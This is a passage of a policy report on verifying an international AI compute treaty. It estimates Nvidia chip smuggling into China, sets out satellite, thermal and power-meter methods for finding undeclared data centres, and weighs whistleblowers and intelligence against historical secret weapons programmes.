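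### How far the published estimates are independent

Large-scale smuggling is recent. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an earlier report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that smuggling was limited but might grow. In *Written Testimony* to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen knew of no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, but had heard from industry sources that big H100 operations were under way by early 2024. The published estimates are therefore mostly for 2024 and 2025.

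| Estimate | Chips (90% interval) | H100e (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| ChinaTalk, cumulative | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
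| Epoch AI, cumulative | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the CNAS estimate, which they round to 140,000 chips. They simulated two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies that order large volumes directly from server builders and send part of the hardware on to China.

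The estimates differ more in computing power than in chip counts because they are based on different mixes of chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that 83% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67% and included more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, while ChinaTalk assumed a smaller share. One Blackwell B200 has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s.

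Each of the three medians is well inside the other estimates' intervals, but this is weak confirmation because the later estimates build on the first. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its number of sellers for 2024 and its range of sales per seller from CNAS, and received comments from the analysts behind both earlier estimates. ChinaTalk also counted all 140,000 chips in the CNAS figure as H100s. Using the 103,000 H100e in the table instead would lower ChinaTalk's cumulative total from 452,000 to about 415,000.

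Only Epoch AI's diversion route is largely new, and it shares its largest case with ChinaTalk's estimate. When the Supermicro charges became public, that single indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

### Cases that came to light after April 2026

In October 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million in hardware to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment cites an order for 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million in total. If each server held the usual eight chips, the price was about $35,000 a chip, and at that price $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s. That many chips would equal 3% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases, which does not name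 Lui or his company.

The alleged shipments of those 8,500 chips took place in 2023 and 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, so the April median already allowed for chips like these among the undetected ones. The arrest moves them into the detected group and slightly raises the detection rate. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the 8,500 chips by 25% and add 34,000 to the estimate. The estimated total should rise only if new cases are more numerous or larger than the model predicted.

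One allegation may be large enough to have that effect. Grunewald (2026), *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites a press report in which two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, say she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion in shipments that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is about half of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled through 2025. The chips averaged about $31,000 each, the same as in the Supermicro servers. If the mix of chips was also similar, the shipments come to about 420,000 H100e, more than all twelve listed cases combined. It is unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed bought, and so how many the list already includes.

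The evidence on Megaspeed has become more confusing. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia announced that it had identified "substantially" all of the missing chips, but it has not said how many it found in those warehouses. According to Grunewald, Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Reuters examined 110 of the company's internal contract approvals, worth $13.3 billion, and Mint's *Inside Megaspeed's $13.3 billion AI deals* reports that they contain no evidence of hardware reaching China. The US government has confirmed a criminal investigation but announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If all its chips are where they should be, the discounted total at a 25% detection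 rate falls from 610,000 H100e to about 430,000.

The Supermicro allegations look firmer than they did in April. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Ting-Wei Sun, one of the three defendants, has admitted conspiring to violate the export controls. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty. There also seem to be too many servers for the Bangkok company that reportedly received them. Grunewald notes that the company would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to run them, and Thailand has only a few hundred.

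Smaller cases show that smugglers use many routes. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted chips sent to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth just $13.4 million in total, but C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the available records.

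### Why a treaty cannot simply adopt the 25%

The detection rate for smuggling applies when traders deceive the seller's government and the buyer's government tolerates the trade. A treaty should raise this rate by letting inspectors look for chips inside the destination country. They could check hardware at declared sites against a register, so a diverted chip could be discovered for as long as it was running there, as well as during shipment.

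More money for enforcement would help too. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces the chip controls, had an enforcement budget of about $55 million. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases.

But a state hiding chips from inspectors would not let shops advertise them, so most of the resale evidence would disappear, and journalists would have fewer people to interview. The state could also use its customs and intelligence services to conceal the chips. Prosecutors already allege that Lui sold servers to the Chinese government, and US officials suspect Alice Huang of being a Chinese spy, an accusation Beijing rejects.

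Even private smugglers have deceived inspectors. According to the Supermicro indictment, Sun helped set up dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. Allen cites a press investigation that found that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines before an inspection. The same trick could fool treaty inspectors who relied on printed labels, so they would need a way to identify the actual chips.

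The 25% is the share of smuggled chips that eventually comes to light, but treaty verifiers need the probability of detecting a particular project. Suppose a state secretly imports 100,000 chips in 20 consignments of 5,000. If each consignment independently has a 25% chance of being discovered, the chance that all 20 escape is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. If all 20 pass through one front company, which investigators have a 25% chance of exposing, the chance that all escape is 75%. Investigators find a quarter of the chips on average in both cases, so verifiers cannot work out from the 25% alone which case they face.

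Discovery can also come too late to stop a training run. Lui was arrested about two years after the last alleged shipment. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia argues it had the Commerce Department's permission. Eight months is long enough for two 100-day training runs.

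### Smuggled chips are not always hidden

Some owners of smuggled chips in China make little effort to conceal them. C4ADS found Chinese government records showing that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips over six months. Grunewald describes Chinese financing filings according to which the AI developer Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. The distributor reportedly bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are right, the servers' owner has left a public record of hardware that the United States tried to keep out of China, and China could include it in a treaty declaration like any other hardware.

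A state can also hide chips that nobody smuggled, such as those its own industry makes. The 660,000 H100e figure is therefore neither an estimate of China's hidden compute nor an upper bound on it. Some smuggled chips may be of limited use for a large training run. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could repair them.

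The chip balance cannot confirm the smuggling estimate either, because errors elsewhere in the balance can be larger than the estimate. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in how it handled Oracle's chips, which had inflated the holdings of "other" owners by about 1 million H100e, more than its median estimate for all smuggling. Two weeks later, it added smuggled chips to its ownership data, so adding them to a later version would count them twice.

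When a treaty began, smuggled chips would be harder to account for than H20s sold legally to China. Inspectors could use Nvidia's sales records to identify missing H20s, but for smuggled chips those records list buyers in places such as Malaysia or Singapore. If China left smuggled chips out of its declaration, the shortage would first appear in those countries, and inspectors would still have to work out where the chips had gone. Negotiators could reduce the problem by letting owners register smuggled chips without penalty, because a company that expects to lose its hardware has a reason not to report it, even if its government intends to comply.

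## Finding undeclared data centres by power, cooling and construction

Unregistered chips still need a building, electricity and cooling to train anything. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site that draws 10 megawatts (MW) must remove about 10 MW of heat throughout a training run. Verifiers who have lost track of the chips can look for the electrical load, the heat, or the equipment and construction needed for power and cooling.

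Large sites are fairly easy to recognise from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents a public directory of AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup diesel generators beside the building, and a substation connecting the site to the grid. In China, a plain rectangular building often covers the substation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts can see such features in images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less, though the small fans on some cooling units are visible only with pixels smaller than 30 centimetres. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

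Analysts can also estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, multiplies by the number of units, and allows for heat that does not come from the computers. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. It believes that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. However, it once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

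### How many chips fit in 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100e. An Nvidia server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. From this, Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, calculate that 20 MW could run about 16,000 H100s, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a facility's total power at around 1.3 times that of its computing equipment. With this overhead, 10,000 H100s need nearly 17 MW, and a 10 MW site can run only about 6,000.

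Newer chips need much less power for the same computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of power for computing equipment, and projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Power per H100e would therefore fall from 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44 in two years. At 0.44 kilowatts per H100e, a 10 MW site with the same overhead would hold more than 17,000 H100e.

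If verifiers can find every site above 10 MW and none below, the largest site they would miss grows each year in H100e, provided the state keeps getting newer, more efficient chips. Chips stockpiled before the treaty would not become more efficient. A Chinese cluster of older or weaker chips would need more power than these figures imply.

### How the signs fade as sites shrink

Koopmanschap and Barten look for the "breaking point" of each detection method, the site size at which it stops working. They first assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. The table combines their analysis with Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimates of the number of data centres worldwide, given as 70% confidence intervals.

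| Size of site | Approximate power | Data centres above this power | What an observer could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | 110–225 | Large halls, a substation, many generators and cooling units |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | 335–1,325 | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | No direct estimate | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
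| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | Ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten infer that between 1,325 and 30,000 sites exceed 1 MW. Strictly, the lower bound should be 335, because the number of sites above 1 MW need only be as large as the number above 10 MW.

A site with 100,000 H100e would be comparable to the one described in Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, which has an estimated 88,000 H100e and 82 MW of power for computing equipment. Satellite images show that site's substation, generators and cooling equipment. Epoch AI could also tell that one building was running, because the turning fans left coloured smears in the image.

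A site of 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Its cooling stands out more than the building itself. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so in the United States they are mostly found on very large buildings. Of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres, 43% have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building anomalous. But 3% is still 30,000 buildings in every million, so analysts also have to consider the size and arrangement of the towers. A data centre's towers stand in tall arrays on the ground, while many commercial buildings have smaller units on the roof.

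Some designs make cooling equipment harder to see from outside. The standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside, though it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such buildings to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. Water-cooled chillers are also usually indoors, according to the Federation of American Scientists, although their cooling towers would be outside.

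A site with 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes also found on or beside hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and uses a type of cooling unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require monitoring of clusters with as few as 16 H100s, which draw about 20 kilowatts and could not be found from orbit.

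### The evidence for the 10 MW limit

The claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW depends on one small project, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it detected all the data centres above 10 MW in its sample. It missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

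Those four were the only sites in the sample below 10 MW, so it had none between 3.2 and 10 MW. The program might have found a 5 MW site if Clymer had included one. Given this gap, 10 MW is a convenient threshold, with some support from the economics of cooling towers.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of sites above 10 MW, which determines how much the perfect score is worth. If a program finds all n sites in a random sample, its true miss rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

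1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 14% for 20 sites and 3% for 100. They also do not report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres, which matters because a program that labelled every large building a data centre would also score 100%.

This kind of test can include only data centres whose locations are already known, and these may be easier to recognise than the rest. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect. The limit could therefore be too high or too low.

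### What open sources have found

Epoch AI's directory, the Frontier Data Centers Hub, provides a larger but looser test. By 6 November 2026, it covered an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing power (90% interval 30% to 78%), up from the 15% that 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported for a year earlier. A small research group achieved this increase using commercial images and public documents, so a lack of searching must explain much of the earlier gap.

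The searches usually began with a newspaper report or company announcement that named a town or county. Analysts then checked images of the area for cleared land and familiar-looking buildings. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI found them in Madison County by comparing buildings there with those at an Amazon site in Indiana. It also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for one of Meta's. Permits then supplied details such as the number of generators.

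A secret programme would offer few of these leads, so the 45% is not a detection rate for hidden sites. The missing 55% also overstates how much Epoch AI's search missed, because it looks mainly for the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that began operating before 2024. Epoch AI warns that centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. If the world has deployed between 30 and 40 million H100e, around 20 million are in buildings that the directory does not list. Under a treaty, verifiers would rely on the owners to declare most of them.

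Satellite images are better suited to checking those declarations. The Federation of American Scientists examined images of two data centres, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, and found inconsistencies between the owners' announcements and the activity on the ground. But images cannot show which chips are inside, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from others. Satellites would not expose a state that hid chips in an ordinary, publicly known data centre.

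### Heat and electricity

Infrared images can show whether a building is in use. Scher and Thiergart note that a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. In December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal satellite image at 3.5-metre resolution that it says reveals activity at the cooling systems and substations of a data centre in Texas. At that resolution, a 12-metre container would be three or four pixels long and less than one wide. The Texas site was also a bitcoin mine, and inspectors would have to tell such mines apart from AI clusters.

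Electricity records also fail to distinguish data centres from some other large users. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a data centre's load is high and nearly flat, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cold stores have similar loads. Cryptocurrency mines do too, and the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A utility would notice a new 10 MW customer but could not tell from the size of the load what the customer was doing.

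Much faster power readings might help with that. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether a meter could detect this rhythm, assuming a drop of about 30% during each pause. The study uses synthetic data from a model of a data centre, though the training part is based partly on published measurements. A real meter would measure the combined draw of many chips through the building's power equipment. Operators may also install batteries that smooth the load to protect the grid, though a meter on the batteries would still detect the rhythm. Even if the method works, somebody has to install the meter, so it is mainly useful at sites that inspectors already know about.

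Analysts disagree about how much cooperation energy monitoring needs. Wasil and colleagues put it among the methods that require little or no access to the suspected state. Koopmanschap and Barten think it requires the utility's help, which a hostile government could forbid. Both can be right, because getting a customer's meter readings requires permission but observing a site by thermal satellite does not. For a site of 1 MW or less, the meter readings would be much more informative than the satellite images.

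### Why small sites are lost among innocent ones

A search produces false alarms in proportion to the number of innocent sites it covers. If there are h hidden sites and n innocent ones, and a method flags a share d of the hidden sites and a share f of the innocent, then the share of flagged sites that are really violations is

(h × d) / (h × d + n × f)

Suppose a state has hidden 100,000 H100e in ten sites of 10,000 each, and has 500 innocent sites with a similar load. A method that flags 90% of hidden sites and 5% of innocent ones would produce 9 true alarms and 25 false ones. Inspectors could visit all 34 sites in a few months.

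Now suppose the state splits the same chips among 1,000 sites of 100 each, hidden among a million businesses with similar power use. If the method worked equally well, it would produce 900 true alarms and 50,000 false ones, so fewer than one flagged site in 50 would be a violation. If there were only one such site, the figure would be about one in 56,000. In practice, the method would also work far less well, because a container with ordinary air conditioning has no unusual features to flag.

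These inputs are invented, but the populations are realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that millions of mid-size American businesses use enough power to conceal a 0.1 MW load. For large data centres, Pilz and Heim's 2023 count is probably now too low, and they suspected at the time that they had missed sites in China. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) covers 403 large data centres in the United States, with a median capacity of 36 MW. If the United States has a third of the world's large data centres, as Pilz and Heim estimate for data centres in general, the world total would be about 1,200, close to the top of their range.

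A second, independent check sharply reduces false alarms. If inspectors visited only sites flagged by two such methods, false alarms among the million businesses would fall from 50,000 to 2,500, while 810 of the 1,000 hidden sites would still be flagged. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with power records for this reason, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of electricity.

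### When a state hides the site deliberately

All these breaking points assume that the owner is not trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if their owners actively conceal them, though they consider the upper end difficult. This range is well below their bound of about a million missing chips, but it is a judgement rather than a calculation, and they acknowledge that the effects of concealment are very uncertain. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site of 100,000 H100e is feasible only under demanding conditions, and recommends watching the few specialised suppliers that could help build one.

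Inspectors could also watch suppliers to find more conventional sites. Pilz and Heim write that building a data centre requires many specialised inputs, often with long waiting times, and that a typical 20 MW centre costs $100 million to $200 million, excluding chips. Inspectors could use sales of large chillers, transformers and generators to list buildings to check. The list would be least reliable where the manufacturers answer to the suspected government, and useless for small sites, which can run on equipment that thousands of other businesses buy.

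A state could keep a site out of the utility's records by generating its own electricity, which Koopmanschap and Barten warn may become normal for data centres anyway. But the state would then have to hide the generating plant too. Gas turbines are larger than backup generators and have exhaust stacks that are visible in satellite images, so evading a check of utility records can make satellite imagery more useful.

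Epoch AI uses free, frequently updated images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites to work out when land was cleared and roofs went up. A verifier with an archive of such images from before the treaty could check, even years later, when a suspicious building appeared and what was there before. This helps less if the state installs its chips in an existing building.

Inspectors can resolve what images and records leave uncertain by entering a building to see whether it is full of servers. Underground sites are harder to check, but Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that nearby seismic sensors could help confirm a suspicion. The 2025 draft treaty provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors can demand to see a suspicious site. If the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose starting with a request for clarification, then moving on to focused investigations, more intrusive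 monitoring, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties.

Governments may refuse to allow enough inspections. In the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the number of inspections became a central dispute. According to War on the Rocks, the numbers each side proposed were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The two sides could not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. An AI treaty that allowed ten challenge inspections a year might eventually cover the 34 flagged buildings in the earlier example, but not thousands.

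### One large site or many small ones

Splitting a stockpile across several sites makes each site harder to detect but gives inspectors more sites to find. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a single site of 100,000 H100e, so the state has a 10% chance of escaping detection. If the state splits the stockpile across k sites, and inspectors find each one independently with probability p, the chance that they find none is (1 − p)^k. Splitting therefore improves the state's chance of hiding the whole stockpile only if p is below 1 − 0.1^(1/k).

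| Number of sites | H100e at each | Splitting helps if the chance of finding each site is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 21% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.23% |

Most sites of 10,000 H100e can be detected if they are not concealed. If concealment reduced the chance of finding each one to 50%, the chance that all ten would escape detection would be about one in a thousand, so the state would do better with one large site. Splitting helps the state only if the sites are so well hidden, or so small, that they are almost never detected. The detection rate would have to be below 2.3%, and we cannot tell from Clymer's results whether it is, because four misses out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 50%.

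As with smuggled consignments, the calculation holds only if each discovery is independent of the others. A hundred sites that share a builder or a disguise might all be found together or all be missed.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the search for small sites intractable because they want verifiers to find every site above the threshold. Catching the state in a violation is easier because it requires finding only one. If 1,000 hidden sites were spread among a million businesses, inspectors who chose buildings at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one after about 2,300 visits. But one site would hold only 100 of the state's 100,000 H100e, and the government could blame it on a careless company. The other 99,900 would still be running, and their usefulness would depend on how well the state could train one model across hundreds of sites.

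## How leaks and intelligence limit a hidden project

The people who installed the chips in a small data centre know what is in it, even if it looks like an ordinary business from outside. One of them may report it to the verifiers, contradict a colleague in an interview, or defect. A foreign intelligence service may recruit an insider (human intelligence), intercept the project's communications (signals intelligence), or break into its computers. Baker and colleagues think these methods could still work if a state spread its chips over very many tiny sites, because this would probably require many accomplices.

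### What the verification papers propose

Wasil and colleagues want governments to offer whistleblowers money, anonymous channels and legal protection across borders. Their precedent is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 to settle a case over its misuse of customer funds, and the three people who reported it later received $83 million. A treaty violation might not produce a fine to share, so the treaty's members would have to fund the rewards.

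Rewards are of little use to employees who cannot reach the verifiers, so both papers recommend regular meetings in person. Baker and colleagues would also let employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, so they can recognise a false declaration. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a stricter version in which each designated employee regularly travels to a neutral facility. Ideally, each would give only a yes or no about compliance, and the facility would pool the answers before either government saw them. Whistleblowers and their families might also receive permanent sanctuary in a third country.

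Harack and colleagues doubt that even this would work against a determined government, which could hide the violation from everyone on the list, choose only loyal staff, or threaten their relatives. They therefore assume that whistleblower schemes are useful in open settings such as academic research but not for secret government projects. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, though they say that how well such a scheme works depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. The two papers differ mainly over whether a state could do everything it needed using only people it trusts.

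Interviews have a similar weakness. A group with a cover story may contradict itself under questioning, but only if inspectors can question the right people. Harack and colleagues also expect states to refuse probing interviews when the stakes are high, because staff might reveal unrelated secrets. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list. They note that better lie detectors would help but do not recommend developing them, since governments could abuse the technology.

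Verifiers could also track where AI researchers work. The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. If a few dozen of them left their jobs and stopped publishing, somebody might notice. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried work on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. But a state could train researchers no foreigner had heard of. Harack and colleagues point out that a government can show what a known team is doing much more easily than it can show that no other team exists.

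Intelligence agencies can look for a hidden project without the suspected state's permission. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to national agencies, which have decades of experience, and suggest that smaller countries could rely on the great powers' interest in catching each other. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human sources more important. According to the article, AI will make technical collection cheap but will also flood analysts with noise and disinformation. However, counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where an intelligence officer will meet a source.

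Public information is not enough to tell how often leaks or intelligence would expose a hidden AI project. Baker and colleagues leave whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence out of their list of research problems, partly because their research is unclassified. There is some evidence that AI workers are willing to talk. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a page of whistleblower case studies, covers 30 selected cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders spoke anonymously, 16 of them about AI safety. But the threat of a long prison sentence would deter many people who would otherwise risk their careers to speak.

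### How many people a hidden project needs

Contributor lists for published models give some idea of the size of a research team. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. The "core" contributors numbered 85, 222 and 712. Part of the variation arises because companies define a contributor differently. A secret project could manage without some of these people because it has no product to launch, but the lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres.

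The table gives a rough count of everyone who works on the project at some point. The figures are assumptions, and those for research draw on the contributor lists. They also assume that the state builds or substantially converts its sites.

| Work | One site of 10,000 H100e | One site of 100,000 H100e | Ten sites of 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and moving chips | 10–50 | 30–200 | 30–200 |
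| Construction and fitting out | 100–500 | 500–3,000 | 1,000–5,000 |
| Operation and guarding | 30–100 | 100–300 | 300–1,000 |
| Research and engineering | 50–300 | 100–600 | 100–600 |
| Total | 190–950 | 730–4,100 | 1,430–6,800 |

On these assumptions, ten times as many chips require only about four times as many people. A large purchase does not need many more buyers than a small one, and the Supermicro indictment names three people in a scheme worth up to $2.5 billion. Splitting the 100,000 H100e among ten sites nearly doubles the workforce, because each site needs its own builders, technicians and guards. A state that splits its chips to avoid satellite detection therefore increases the number of people who could reveal the project.

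Baker and colleagues warn that AI may take over much of the research and engineering. Based on the table, removing all the researchers would cut the number of people in the 10,000 H100e project by about 30% and at the single large site by about 15%. Most of the remaining people do physical work. A state could reduce their number by using a suitable building it already has, or it could hire construction workers who never learn what the building is for.

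Workers can hardly report a project they do not understand. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, and most of them did not know what they were making. If a treaty included a public list of declared data centres, an electrician who had wired an unlisted one would know that something was wrong without knowing what the chips were computing. But a complete public list may be unobtainable because, as Harack and colleagues point out, armed forces may not want rivals to know where their chips are.

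### Four secret programmes

Past weapons programmes offer a rough base rate for how long a state can keep a large project secret.

| Programme | Size | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Nearly 129,000 workers at peak | About one year from Soviet intelligence, three from the public | Soviet spies, then the US government's own announcement |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | Several thousand people | About nine years | A defector and inspections after the 1991 Gulf War |
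| Iran's Fordow enrichment plant | Designed for about 3,000 centrifuges; workforce unknown | At least two years from the public, less from Western intelligence | Western intelligence services |
| Soviet Biopreparat | About 30,000 people | About 16 years | A senior scientist's defection in 1989 |

The United States kept the Manhattan Project secret from Germany and Japan until it bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. It did not keep the project secret from the Soviet Union, which had sources in Britain's bomb programme before the American project formally began and later had several at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The Soviet case matters more for a treaty than the German one, because one well-informed rival is enough to raise the alarm.

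Iraq turned to secret enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. It did some of the work at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the 1940s and which Western analysts considered obsolete. Iraq's use of it became known after the Gulf War, when a defector described it and inspectors photographed trucks carrying away the equipment.

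Iran built Fordow inside a mountain near the city of Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders revealed it. Iran said the project began in 2007, though satellite images suggested that construction had begun earlier. American officials said they had known about the site for several years. The plant was not yet enriching uranium when the three leaders revealed it.

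Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, developed biological weapons from about 1973, after the Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning them. An anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 made Western governments suspicious, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Ten years later, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. The Soviet government still denied the programme existed, and parts of the work continued for some time.

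If the Manhattan Project counts as hidden for one year and Fordow for two, the four programmes total 28 years of secrecy and four exposures, an exposure rate of about 14% a year. Even if the four were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from roughly 4% to 37% because there are so few cases.

These cases are not a random sample, because programmes that nobody ever discovered are missing from the list. If there were two more that each stayed secret for ten years, the rate would fall from 14% to about 8%, but nobody knows how many there were. Governments sometimes disclose such programmes themselves. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, which foreign governments had suspected but not confirmed. There is also a smaller bias in the other direction. Historians write more about a programme that stayed secret for 16 years than about one that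 a neighbour noticed within months, so a list of famous cases leaves out many of the quick failures.

### Does a larger workforce leak sooner?

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* includes, in a list of objections to the feasibility of secrecy, that the risk of leaks grows with the number of people who know and with the importance of what they know. If each of n people independently has a probability e of exposing the project in a given year, the project's yearly chance of exposure is

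h = 1 − (1 − e)^n

The historical cases give very different values for e. If Biopreparat had 30,000 employees throughout its 16 years, it accumulated 480,000 person-years before the decisive defection. At that rate, a project of 1,000 people would have only a 0.6% chance of exposure over three years.

Los Alamos had about 6,000 staff at its peak. Within two years of its opening, at least three of them, Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were passing secrets to the Soviet Union. That is about one spy per 4,000 person-years. At that rate, the same project of 1,000 people would have a 53% chance of exposure.

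The two figures differ partly because they cover different groups of people. Most of Biopreparat's 30,000 employees probably knew too little to expose it, whereas Los Alamos housed the most sensitive work. The two governments also differed. Soviet scientists could rarely travel abroad and had reason to fear for their families, while Los Alamos recruited quickly from several countries and included people who sympathised with the Soviet Union. The 0.6% figure supports Harack and colleagues' pessimism about closed states, while the 53% figure shows what can happen when a capable intelligence service finds willing sources among the people who know most. An estimate based on headcount alone could fall anywhere between them.

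### The arithmetic of time

With a constant yearly chance of exposure h, the chance that a project stays hidden for T years is (1 − h)^T.

| Yearly chance of exposure | Hidden after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 14% | 86% | 64% | 22% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 11% |

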